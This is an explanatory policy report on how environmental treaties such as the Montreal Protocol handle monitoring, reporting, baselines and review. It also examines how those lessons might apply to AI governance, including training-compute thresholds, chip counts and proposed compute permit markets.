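# Monitoring, reporting and information sharing in environmental treaties as models for AI governance

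## What environmental treaties ask states to report, and why AI governance looks to them

An environmental treaty is a binding agreement among many states on an environmental problem, such as the thinning of the ozone layer or the trade in endangered animals. The states that join it, and in many cases the European Union, are its parties. Lawyers call such a treaty a "multilateral environmental agreement", and more than five hundred now exist, according to *Options for Strengthening Accountability Mechanisms in Global Environmental Governance* (Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen and Dahl, 2025). Nearly all the large ones oblige each party to send in regular reports, which fall due on fixed dates whatever has happened. Their contents depend on the problem. Parties to the ozone treaty report the quantities of certain chemicals they made, imported and exported. Parties to the climate treaties report greenhouse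 gas emissions and the policies meant to reduce them, and parties to the wetlands treaty describe the sites they have protected.

Researchers in AI governance, the study of rules and institutions for managing the risks of artificial intelligence, have taken an interest in these reporting systems because governments face a similar lack of information about AI. A government worried about advanced AI needs to know what is happening in other countries and inside frontier developers, the few companies that train models at or near the limit of current capability, but it currently has few ways to find out.

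### How an environmental treaty works

Governments often build an environmental treaty in two steps. They begin with a framework convention, which states a goal, commits the parties to cooperate and sets up the bodies that will run the treaty, but describes the parties' duties only in general terms. Later they negotiate protocols, which are further treaties under the convention that set specific duties. A state can join the convention without joining a protocol. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a chapter on whether AI governance could use the same design, notes that few proposals for governing AI have looked at treaty models. The Council of Europe has nonetheless called its AI treaty, the first binding one, a framework convention.

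The ozone treaties show the two steps. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments agreed to study and protect the ozone layer without limiting any chemical. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they set dated limits on the production and consumption of named chemicals. By 2001, the parties had adjusted the protocol five times and amended it four times, and it covered 96 substances (Raustiala, *Reporting and Review Institutions in 10 Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, 2001). They are now finishing the phase-out of one family of substitutes, the HCFCs, and cutting back another, the HFCs (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026*, 2026).

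The parties to a treaty make decisions at a meeting held every year or every few years, which some treaties call a conference of the parties. A permanent staff, called the secretariat, collects the reports and prepares the meetings. Expert bodies advise the parties. The ozone treaty has three such panels, on the science, on environmental effects, and on technology and economics. Governments nominate the members, who serve in a personal capacity. The panels periodically produce scientific assessments, which summarize for governments what is known and how certain it is.

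A party to the ozone treaty sends its figures to the secretariat in Nairobi. The staff have no formal power to verify or question the figures, but when one conflicts with other data they send the party a "request for clarification", which parties generally answer. The secretariat then summarises the totals for the meeting of the parties and refers doubtful cases to an implementation committee of ten government representatives. The committee hears the party's explanation and makes recommendations to the meeting.

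These treaties matter most for the comparison with AI:

- Ozone: under the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol, parties phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and, since a later amendment, cut back HFCs, which warm the climate.
- Climate: the 1992 framework convention led to the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, with numerical emission limits for industrialised countries, and to the Paris Agreement of 2015, under which each party chooses its own target.
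- Wildlife trade: under CITES, the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species, parties control cross-border trade in listed animals and plants through permits.
- European air pollution: the 1979 convention on long-range air pollution has protocols on sulphur and other pollutants that drift across borders.
- Hazardous chemicals and waste: the Basel Convention of 1989 governs shipments of hazardous waste, and the later Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions govern trade in dangerous chemicals and the elimination of long-lasting pollutants.
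- Biodiversity: the 1992 convention contains broad duties to conserve species and habitats, and a more specific protocol on the safe handling of genetically modified organisms.
- Public access: the Aarhus Convention of 1998 gives citizens rights to environmental information, to a say in decisions and to legal remedies.

### Reporting and the three kinds of review

In a study for the UN Environment Programme, law professor Raustiala compared ten treaties, from the 1971 convention on wetlands to the 1994 convention on desertification. He also interviewed secretariat staff, because practice often differed from the treaty text. He divided the work into four activities.

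| Activity | Question | Example | Extent in the ten treaties, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | What does the party say it has done? | Ozone parties file yearly statistics on production, imports and exports | Formal duty in nine |
| Review of implementation | What laws, agencies and programmes has the party put in place? | Expert teams visit industrialised countries to check and supplement their climate reports | Fewer than half |
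| Review of compliance | Does the party's conduct match the rule? | In 1995 Russia, Poland and three other countries brought their own breaches to the ozone committee, which reviewed their recovery plans | One formal procedure (ozone), with a near equivalent in CITES |
| Review of effectiveness | Has the treaty changed behaviour in the direction it was meant to? | Parties to the Basel Convention must evaluate the treaty at least every six years | Rare, usually a single study |

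All three kinds of review depend on the reports, many of which never arrived. Governments were also slow to accept the more sensitive forms of review. None of the ten treaties included a full compliance procedure (the agreed steps for handling a missing report or a breach) in its original text, although several allowed the parties to add one later. Compliance and review procedures have expanded since 2001. Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen and Dahl list a compliance committee under the Paris Agreement and collective reviews of progress on climate and biodiversity.

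According to Raustiala, states accept reporting and review mainly because they provide reassurance. When each state will restrain itself only if the others do, credible information lets willing states see that the others are not cheating. Review also strengthens people within a country who want the treaty carried out, and it lets governments learn from one another's attempts. The reassurance argument applies to AI with little change, since a common reason for not slowing down is the belief that a rival will not slow down.

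### Why high compliance can mean little

Raustiala gives several reasons for caution about judging a treaty by how many parties obey it, all of which follow from his definitions of compliance and effectiveness. Compliance is a match between conduct and a rule, whatever produced the match. Effectiveness is the extent to which the treaty causes changes in behaviour that further its aims. A treaty can therefore have high compliance but very little effectiveness.

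States can meet treaty obligations without making any effort. Many members of the international whaling convention comply fully with its ban on commercial whaling because they have never hunted whales. After the Soviet Union collapsed, several countries met their pollution commitments because their factories had closed, though this compliance was likely to end when their economies recovered. Governments also write their own obligations, so they can set a standard they already meet. By contrast, some states that signed an ambitious, non-binding declaration on nitrogen oxides under the European air pollution treaty missed the target, yet the declaration led to marked changes in behaviour in some cases. A demanding rule may therefore do more good than a lenient one, even if many states break it.

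Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen and Dahl find the same pattern a quarter of a century later. Binding duties tend to be procedural, such as submitting a plan or a report, and countries with enough staff mostly fulfil them. Each party usually decides how ambitious its plan is. Under the biodiversity convention, the parties fully achieved none of the twenty targets they had set for 2020.

An AI agreement could easily repeat this. In late 2025, the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) listed frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published for managing the risks of their models. If an agreement required only that companies publish such a framework, those four would comply fully from the start, but their compliance would not show whether anything had become safer.

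### Specific duties and the growth of review

Raustiala found that the treaties with the most specific duties had the most developed review systems. The Montreal Protocol, with its schedules of chemicals and dates, had the most elaborate system, followed by CITES, with its lists of species and permits. The conventions on migratory species and desertification had the least elaborate. A treaty's age made no difference. The climate convention began to acquire a compliance procedure only after the Kyoto Protocol set numerical targets. Many duties under the biodiversity convention, by contrast, were too general to tell whether a party had broken them.

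A reviewer cannot check a duty that nobody can state precisely. But ten treaties are too few to show that precise drafting by itself brings strong review. Both may result from a third factor, since governments that care a great deal about an outcome will probably write exact rules and also pay for inspectors. Raustiala's comparison with arms control suggests this, as he concludes that governments accept surprisingly intrusive review when they want an outcome badly enough. He also reports a possible trade-off, in which negotiators accept strict duties but weaken the review of them, or accept strong review but weaken the duties. For AI, the safer reading is that specific duties are necessary for serious review but may well not be sufficient.

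### Police patrols and fire alarms

Raustiala describes two ways of detecting treaty breaches, using terms from research on the US Congress. In a "police patrol", a central body looks for problems systematically, as the ozone secretariat does when it reviews every party's figures each year. In a "fire alarm", the central body investigates only after a state, a citizen or a campaign group complains.

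Complaint systems take little effort to run, because the people who complain already have the information, and they cover more ground than a small secretariat can. But they work only when someone has a reason to complain and a practical way to do it. Governments filed about 150 cases with the World Trade Organization in its first years, because a breach of trade rules costs identifiable firms money. A North American procedure that lets citizens complain about poor enforcement of environmental law drew nearly thirty submissions between 1995 and 2001. Only two had led to a completed factual record, which had no legal force.

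None of the ten environmental treaties had a formal alarm for citizens in 2001. The Aarhus Convention has one, which citizens have used frequently, according to Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen and Dahl. Alarms that only states can raise have done worse. Raustiala thought them unlikely to work in environmental treaties, because the harm is spread thinly and states strongly dislike accusing one another. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, finds a similar reluctance in arms control, where states do not call for special inspections when a great power backs the suspect. It proposes that under an AI treaty, unusual patterns of computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, without an accuser, which would in effect be a patrol run by instruments. A citizen alarm for AI would look quite different, because most people with inside knowledge work for the AI companies.

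### Why compare AI with environmental treaties at all?

Most of the literature takes its models from nuclear weapons governance rather than environmental treaties. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field and found that nuclear models dominate proposals about catastrophic risk. Two other papers give good reasons for this. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear arms control dealt with risks of comparable size and offers the longest record of hostile superpowers building ways to verify each other's conduct. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties are the strongest precedents because they combine legal duties with technical inspection.

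This side's best evidence comes from the history of biological weapons. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, recount how the Soviet Union joined the treaty banning such weapons but secretly kept developing them until defectors exposed the programme. That treaty had no inspections and relied on states to share information voluntarily. Environmental treaties also rely mainly on what parties report about themselves. A state that saw AI as decisive for its security would have at least as strong a motive to lie.

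Critics of the nuclear model point to differences between AI and nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy, and that a model built around weapons therefore exaggerates how far governments can stop it spreading. Environmental treaties have always dealt with ordinary commercial goods, such as refrigerants, fuel and timber. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) observes that nuclear weapons posed a known and quantifiable danger from early on. Nobody needed persuading of that danger after Hiroshima, but experts still disagree about the risks of AI. Environmental treaties have long been negotiated while the science was unsettled, and the UN's new scientific panel on AI follows the example of the climate panel.

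The ozone precedent may not fully apply to AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes its success to clear scientific consensus, identifiable alternative technologies and financial arrangements that made joining attractive to developing countries. One coolant can replace another, but AI has no agreed substitute.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes a middle position that seems right. Like nuclear and biological weapons, AI carries a substantial chance of catastrophe, and as with environmental problems, restraint may mean giving up short-term economic gains. His survey therefore covers the ozone and climate treaties as well as six arms treaties. Raustiala attributes the intrusive inspections of arms control to the kind of harm involved, since a hidden missile directly threatens a particular rival, while ozone loss hurts everyone a little. The choice between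 the two models matters less than the argument over it suggests, because some AI activities resemble the missile and others the ozone loss. A state would be reckless to accept a rival's word about a secret military project, but it would be odd to send inspectors to check every routine statistic. Environmental treaties have most to offer on routine reporting because they organise it for nearly two hundred states, which arms control treaties between two or three powers seldom had to do.

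### Four differences between AI and environmental problems

None of the ten treaties Raustiala studied required firms to report regularly to the treaty body. Governments gathered the data and passed it on, even for ozone-depleting chemicals, where industrial firms sometimes had the best figures. This worked tolerably well because states already ran customs posts and permit offices. In AI, a handful of frontier developers hold most of the important information, such as training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) and safety test results. A government may not have this information itself, and most governments have no frontier developer to ask.

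Many of those facts are also commercial or military secrets. The problem is milder in environmental treaties. The ozone committee leaves confidential information out of its public reports, but a country's output of a refrigerant reveals little about how to make it, whereas details of how a company trained a model could help a competitor or a foreign army. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed method for verifying compliance with the biological weapons treaty because of concerns about proprietary information. With AI, both companies and defence ministries would raise this objection.

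Reporting under environmental treaties is also slow relative to AI development. Finke settled on four months as the notice a state should give before leaving an agreement that capped training compute, because developers had built the fastest frontier data centre to date in about that time. The quickest plan for a data centre drawing a gigawatt of power allowed twelve months. He also estimated that American models led Chinese ones by about seven months. Parties to the ozone treaties report once a year, and parties to the migratory species convention report once every three years. A new data centre could be built, and the leading country could change, between one report and the next.

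Finally, AI development leaves no trace in a shared environment that would reveal what a state has failed to report. Ozone-depleting chemicals and greenhouse gases mix into the atmosphere, so scientists in one country can detect emissions that another has not reported. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), for example, records discrepancies between atmospheric monitoring and the HFC emissions that parties had reported. Data centres do take up land and draw electricity, but these signs are local and often controlled by the company or state with something to hide. They also don't show what the computers are computing. The contrast is sharpest with the ozone and climate treaties. Wildlife smuggling leaves no trace in the atmosphere either, and parties to CITES have had to rely on permits and on trade records kept by both the exporting and the importing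 country.

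## Deciding what to count: units, thresholds and exemptions

The limits in the Montreal Protocol apply to consumption, which UNEP's *Article 1* defines as production plus imports minus exports. The name is misleading because a chemical counts as consumed once it enters a country's market, even if it then sits in a warehouse for years. Factories and customs offices can supply the three totals, and nobody measures how much refrigerant a country's repair shops use in a year.

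The definition of production is also narrow. Each party subtracts the chemicals it destroyed by approved methods and those its factories used up as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals. Recycled chemicals and gas already sealed inside a refrigerator or other finished product don't count. A party that destroys or exports more than it makes and imports has a negative total. For 2024, the European Union reported minus 292.4 weighted tonnes of CFCs, the original ozone-destroying refrigerants, according to UNEP's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2025).

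### Adding up different chemicals

A tonne of one controlled chemical can do far more damage than a tonne of another, so the parties weight each chemical before adding up the total. Under UNEP's *Article 3*, a party multiplies the tonnage of each ozone-depleting chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, and the tonnage of each HFC by its global warming potential. Global warming potential compares the heat a gas traps over a set period with the heat trapped by the same mass of carbon dioxide.

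Suppose a country makes no HFCs itself. It imports 100 tonnes of HFC-134a and 50 tonnes of HFC-32, and exports 10 tonnes of HFC-134a. The treaty's weights for the two gases are 1,430 and 675.

- Imports: (100 × 1,430) + (50 × 675) = 176,750
- Exports: 10 × 1,430 = 14,300
- Consumption: 0 + 176,750 − 14,300 = 162,450 tonnes of CO2 equivalent

If the 10 tonnes had gone to a country outside the treaty, the exporter could not have subtracted them, and its consumption would have stayed at 176,750. That rule, in force since 1993, gives exporters a reason to trade only with members.

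The parties chose which published weights to use. UNEP's fact sheet *Global Warming Potential (GWP) of Refrigerants* lists the climate panel's values for HFC-134a: 1,300 in 1995, 1,430 in 2007 and 1,300 again in 2014. The parties wrote 1,430 into the treaty in 2016 and have to use it whatever later research finds. The benefit is that a change in a country's total reflects a change in its chemicals, not a revision in the science. The period over which warming is counted affects the weight much more than these revisions do. Over the treaty's 100 years, the 2007 value is 1,430, but over 20 years it is 3,830. Choosing between the two periods requires a judgement about how much near-term warming matters, which measurement cannot settle.

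### Greenhouse gas inventories

Carbon dioxide comes out of millions of exhaust pipes and chimneys, so governments estimate most of it. The basic equation, as IPCC (2008) gives it in a primer on national inventories, is:

Emissions = activity data × emission factor

Activity data measure how much of an activity took place, such as how many tonnes of coal a country burned. The emission factor is the amount of gas released per unit of that activity. If a country burns a million tonnes of coal and each tonne releases 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the inventory records 2.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

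Countries differ greatly in how well they can estimate the two terms, so the guidelines offer three tiers of method. At tier 1, a government combines readily available statistics with default factors from the guidelines, which should be feasible for any country. Tier 2 requires data specific to the country, and tier 3 usually involves detailed modelling. The higher tiers take more resources, so governments are expected to use them mainly for "key categories", the sources that most affect the national total, its trend or its uncertainty. For example, a country whose emissions come mostly from cattle should use a higher tier for cattle but can use a default factor for its few cement works.

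Inventory compilers also need rules for assigning emissions to countries. Governments report emissions from fuel for international flights and shipping separately from their national totals. Carbon dioxide from road vehicles counts toward the total of the country where the driver bought the fuel. These rules are partly arbitrary, but they stop two countries from counting the same emissions.

Every figure in an inventory is uncertain, and compilers have to estimate by how much. Paciornik, Gillenwater and colleagues (2019), in *Chapter 3* of the updated guidelines, distinguish accuracy from precision. An accurate estimate is not systematically too high or too low, while a precise one varies little when repeated. They tell compilers to remove bias first, because a precise but biased figure is of little use. Compilers usually express the remaining uncertainty as a range with 95% confidence. They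 can combine these ranges with a simple formula or, where errors are large or interdependent, with a computer simulation that draws thousands of random values. When compilers multiply two independent quantities, the formula gives the combined uncertainty as the square root of the sum of the squared percentages. For example, an activity figure with 5% uncertainty and an emission factor with 10% uncertainty give an estimate with about 11% uncertainty.

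None of this helps when a government reports an implausible figure without its method. HFC-23 is a potent greenhouse gas that forms as waste when factories make the refrigerant HCFC-22. In its *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025), the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, notes that Argentina, China, India and Mexico all reported generating the gas in 2024, but only China reported emitting any. Studies have found appreciable leaks even at plants with the best equipment. The group rightly asked for the methods behind the other three countries' zeros, because without them nobody can tell whether the factories are very clean or the estimates are careless.

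### Feedstock

The Montreal Protocol's largest exemption is for feedstock, meaning chemicals that a factory turns into something else. The 1987 wording of UNEP's *Article 1* did not contain this exemption. The parties added it later, on the sensible grounds that these chemicals never reach the ozone layer. Production for feedstock has grown since 2015 and reached 2.16 million tonnes in 2024, according to UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026). That is about ten times the latest combined HCFC consumption of all 147 developing countries under the treaty, which the Environmental Investigation Agency gives as 218,555 tonnes.

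Exempting feedstock assumes that none of it leaks. If 1% escaped during manufacture, transport or storage, 21,600 tonnes a year would be lost without being counted in any party's consumption. The parties exempted feedstock from the limits but not from reporting, which is how they got the 2.16 million tonne figure and could see production grow.

An AI agreement would face pressure for similar exemptions, perhaps for scientific simulation or for chips that only run trained models. The case for them is weaker because a factory uses up a feedstock chemical, whereas a company can switch a data centre within hours from weather forecasting to training a model. An exemption based on purpose would therefore need continuing evidence of how the chips are being used.

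### Baselines

Most of the protocol's limits are percentages of a baseline, the past level of a party's production or consumption. For most developing countries, the HFC baseline is their average HFC consumption in 2020–2022 plus 65% of their older HCFC baseline. Negotiators added the HCFC part because they expected countries giving up HCFCs to switch partly to HFCs.

The Environmental Investigation Agency argues that the addition was far too generous. Botswana used an average of 154,645 tonnes of CO2 equivalent in 2020–2022, but the formula gave it a baseline of 389,992. By 2024 its consumption had risen by 152% and was still 143 tonnes under the limit. The treaty's fund had approved 73 national plans for cutting HFCs, and 61 of them allowed consumption in 2029 to exceed the actual average of the baseline years. The group campaigns for faster cuts, but the Botswana figures are the government's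 own. Some growth was always intended, but Botswana was able to more than double its use and still comply fully.

Parties also ask to change their baselines afterwards. In July 2026, the committee that handles doubtful cases had five such requests to consider, according to UNEP's report of the meeting. Armenia asked for a 56% increase, which the committee had already found insufficiently documented at four meetings. Mali asked for a 273.5% increase after reporting 2024 consumption of more than four times its limit. Belize asked for a 67% cut because its officials had found they had used the wrong unit conversions. The committee accepted Belize's figures, which matched the secretariat's reconciliation of the data, and asked Mali for more evidence.

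Countries can have legitimate reasons to request a higher baseline. Mali's import licensing system was not fully working in the baseline years, and the government had no money for a survey. But countries also have a clear incentive to use these requests to escape a limit. Bosnia and Herzegovina was about 1% over its HFC limit for 2024, and a revised baseline brought it back into compliance without any change in its imports. The parties require invoices, customs papers or surveys to support a request, and these are hardest to find for the years when nobody kept good records.

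This is a reason to collect documented figures on AI computing power early. If governments ever cap computing power at a share of some past level, developers with higher recorded use in the past will get higher allowances. Figures filed before anyone knows the limits are easier to believe than figures reconstructed later.

### Paying factories to destroy waste gas

Under the Kyoto Protocol's Joint Implementation scheme, companies in industrialised countries could earn tradable credits for projects that cut emissions. Several Russian chemical plants earned them by destroying HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride, both very potent greenhouse gases. Because the credits reflected warming potential, a plant got thousands of them for each tonne it destroyed, according to Schneider in Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. In a parallel scheme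 for developing countries, destroying HFC-23 cost less than €1 per tonne of CO2 equivalent, while credits peaked above €24 in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*.

*Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) found that plants had responded by producing more waste gas. According to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*, three large projects removed safeguards from their project documents in 2011 and then raised their output of waste gas to unprecedented levels. Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) describes no corresponding increase in the main products of two or more plants, so higher sales of those products are unlikely to explain the growth there.

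The evidence from the scheme for developing countries is more mixed. A study by the research institute RFF found that some factories had raised production in 2001–2004, while officials were setting their baselines, and later received too many credits. Others received too few, and the two errors may have roughly cancelled out. In Joint Implementation, the errors mostly produced too many credits. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, judged about three-quarters of the scheme's credits unlikely to represent additional cuts, and estimated that using the credits may have left global emissions about 600 million tonnes higher.

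The Russian plants may have accurately recorded every tonne they destroyed, but they could still do harm because they controlled how much there was to destroy. An AI scheme that rewarded developers for each dangerous request their filters blocked, or each flaw they found and fixed before release, would have the same defect.

### Training compute as a unit

The ozone treaty has no reporting threshold, so every party has to report, however little it uses. Nauru exceeded its 2024 HFC limit by 198 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, or about 140 kilograms of HFC-134a, and its case went to the same committee as everyone else's. China's consumption that year was about 600,000 times Nauru's. Lawmakers working on AI, by contrast, have used thresholds to exempt nearly everyone, and they have mostly based those thresholds on training compute.

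Developers count training compute in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb gives a fair estimate for a language model:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on any one token, and only those parameters count.

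A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This total can also be calculated from the hardware. If 16,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second and achieve 40% of that in practice, they will reach the total in about 65 days. This is the inventory formula again, with chip-time as the activity data and operations per second as the factor.

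That model would fall between the two best-known legal thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", as *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains. California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) had already described as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny. The EU figure is a proxy, since the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and only one of its several criteria for designating a model concerns compute.

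*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists the advantages of using training compute as the unit. There are fairly authoritative methods for measuring it, a developer can estimate it before building the model, and the data centre operator may be able to confirm it. A threshold also exempts small developers. In mid-2025, only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and each did so once or twice a year.

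A sharp threshold is hard to apply to an approximate figure. A developer who estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP, give or take 30%, may be on either side of the European threshold. If the inventory guidelines applied, that developer would report the range along with the estimate, and an AI reporting form could easily include both.

### What training compute misses

Algorithms improve, so the same capability needs less compute each year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which favours compute thresholds, concedes that this progress would soon make any fixed threshold out of date. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 6 × 10^24 in four years and fall below both thresholds. Regulators could lower the thresholds to keep up, but the lower thresholds would cover more and more ordinary developers.

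The count leaves out inference, the computation a model performs when people use it. Developers can make a finished model more capable by letting it work longer on each problem or by connecting it to other software and models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observes that the capabilities and risks of AI systems increasingly come from these methods. It concludes that the characteristics of a single model are a poor target for regulation and that regulation should target companies instead.

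Reporting rules need to say whether training compute includes further training after the main run. A developer may teach a model to reason by having it attempt millions of problems and reinforcing the successful attempts, which can take a great deal of compute. The 6 × parameters × tokens rule misses this compute if it counts only the tokens in the original text. California's law adds later training to the total. If a reporting form did not specify whether to include it, different companies would give different answers, much as Zambia overstated its HFC use by reporting both refrigerant blends and the gases they contained.

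Distillation is harder to fix. A small model trained on the outputs of a large one can gain some of its abilities with a fraction of the compute. For example, training a 30-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens generated by the 400-billion-parameter model above takes 9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold. Adding the compute used to generate those tokens brings the total to about 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, still under half the threshold. The small model will probably be weaker than the large one, but its compute is a poor guide to how much weaker.

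Finally, training compute does not reflect how many people use a model or what the model can access. The California report concludes from these gaps that compute thresholds may work best as an easily applied first filter for finding developers who deserve a closer look. The gaps are serious objections to compute as a measure of danger, but they support using it as a filter. A filter only has to be right often enough to make the closer look worthwhile, provided that something else catches small but capable models.

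*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes measuring a model's danger by weighting its training compute, as the ozone parties weight their chemicals. The proposal multiplies the compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how autonomously the model can act and one for how far its reach extends. If the factors were 0.5 and 0.2, the example model's 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP would shrink to 3.6 × 10^24. A coordinator would rescore a model whenever its reach changed. Powerful models would have a small minimum reach factor, so that one confined to a test environment would not score as harmless.

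Unlike the ozone treaty's weights, the proposal's autonomy factor is relative to the most autonomous system seen so far, so an unchanged model's score falls whenever a competitor releases a more autonomous one. This suits the proposal's purpose of deciding how large a safety margin each model needs now, but the scores would be useless for tracking whether risk was rising over the years. Although the ozone parties avoided that problem by fixing their weights, nobody yet knows enough about AI to choose weights that should be fixed.

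### Other things to count

| Unit | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips held | Physical objects with serial numbers and a few manufacturers | Says nothing about what the chips compute |
| Measured capabilities | Closest to what governments worry about | Results depend on the test and on how hard the tester tries |
| Share of AI research done by AI | May give early warning of faster progress | No agreed definition of a share |
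| Incidents | Real harm or near misses | Arrives late, and depends on who notices and reports |

A count of chips resembles the ozone treaty's count of chemicals, since officials can track both from the factory through customs. The count would need weights, because a new chip may do the work of several old ones. It would also need a rule about ownership, because a company in one country may rent chips in a second country from a firm based in a third. The inventory rule for road fuel suggests assigning chips to the country where they are located, whose government can at least inspect them, and recording the user separately.

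Capability tests measure something closer to the risk than compute does, but two laboratories can test the same model and get different results. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* rejects them as the main threshold because no set of tests can cover every danger of an advanced system. The tests also can't be run until the model exists, whereas a developer can estimate compute in advance. The EU gets some of the benefits of both measures by using compute to establish a presumption about a model's capabilities.

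The share of AI research done by AI matters because a laboratory whose models do most of the work of building their successors might advance much faster than outsiders expect. But there is no agreed unit for measuring this share. A company could calculate it from lines of code, experiments run, hours saved or decisions made, and the percentages would differ widely. Until developers settle on a definition, trends within one company will be more informative than comparisons between companies.

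A different problem with incident counts is that a missing report can be ambiguous, as blanks were in the ozone reports. Eight parties left cells blank on their forms for 2024, and the secretariat had to ask each of them whether a blank meant zero, which it did in every case. Similarly, a country that reports no AI incidents may have had none, or it may have nobody looking for them, and a rise in the count can mean that reporting has improved. Incident reports are worth collecting because people can learn from them, but a government that ranked companies by their totals would encourage them to report less.

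No single unit serves every purpose, so a workable form would probably collect figures on training compute and chips from all large developers, who can supply them easily, and reserve detailed capability testing for the models that matter most, as inventory compilers reserve tier 3 methods for key categories.

### Permits for compute

Once officials can count a unit, companies can trade it. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, February 2026) proposes a market in computing power modelled on the EU's carbon market. A regulator would use compute thresholds and signs of capability to define which training runs are high-stakes, and would cap the total compute for such runs in a given period. Developers would need permits for the compute they used and could sell spare permits.

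The number of permits a developer needs would also depend on risk. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards, and their findings would set a multiplier on the compute that permits must cover. A run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP would need permits for 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP with a multiplier of 0.8, and for 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP with a multiplier of 1.5. A developer could therefore save money by investing in safety. The regulator would enforce the system through random audits and rising penalties, and income from permit auctions could pay for auditing and testing in countries that lack them.

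Christoph acknowledges that the comparison has limits, that "compute is not harm", and that permits could only be one of several layers, alongside evaluations and incident reports. The regulator would have to decide which runs count as high-stakes, stop developers from splitting a large run into pieces below the threshold, and keep the monitoring from becoming government surveillance of private research. Europe's carbon market began badly, when governments issued too many permits and the price crashed. Christoph cites a later fall of roughly 47% in the emissions it covers, though other policies and cheaper renewable power contributed.

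A more basic difficulty than any of these seems to be that compute is not interchangeable in the way carbon emissions are. Carbon trading works because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever company emits it. Ten training runs of 10^25 FLOP and one run of 10^26 would use the same number of permits, but the single large run is more likely to produce a model with abilities nobody has seen before. A free market might well move permits towards that run, since the developer nearest the frontier could often pay the most. The risk multiplier could correct for this only if evaluators could judge a model's danger before training it, and compute is counted mainly because that is difficult to do.

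Another proposal from the same winter, *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), avoids the problem because its goal is to reward efficiency. It would cap and trade the computation used to run models, and units of computation are much closer to interchangeable in the energy they use than in the danger they pose.

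## Regular reports: who files them, what they contain and how many arrive

The annual ozone report starts with an import licence. Parties to the Montreal Protocol must license all imports and exports of the chemicals it controls. In a typical country that makes no refrigerants, a company that wants to import HFC-134a applies to the national ozone office, often a handful of people in the environment ministry. The licence names the chemical and a maximum quantity, and customs officers check the cargo against it. Some parties have not reached this stage. UNEP reported in July 2026 that one had gone almost five years without notifying the secretariat of any licensing system.

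After the year ends, the office compares companies' returns with customs records and follows up on any differences to work out how much was imported. Adding up the licences would give too high a figure, because importers don't always bring in as much as they are allowed to. If they held licences for 120 tonnes and brought in 100, the correct figure is 100. Officials then enter the tonnage of each chemical on the secretariat's forms, which cover imports, exports, production, destruction, trade with countries outside the treaty and emissions of HFC-23. A country that only imports enters zeros on most of them. The secretariat's staff apply the ozone and warming weights and compare the result with the country's limit.

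Each year's forms are due by 30 September of the following year. The parties encourage one another to file by 30 June because earlier filing helps the treaty's fund assist developing countries. The figures for 2024 come from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/8*, except the last row, which comes from UNEP's July report.

| Date | Parties that had reported 2024 data | Share of 198 |
|---|---|---|
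| 30 June 2025 (encouraged) | 74 | 37% |
| 30 September 2025 (legal deadline) | 170 | 86% |
| 31 October 2025 | 194 | 98% |
| July 2026 | 197 | 99.5% |

Every party had reported for every year up to 2023. Armenia, the Comoros, Iceland and São Tomé and Príncipe had not sent their 2024 data by the end of October 2025, and the parties declared all four in breach of the reporting duty until their data arrived. By the following July, only Armenia's data was still missing.

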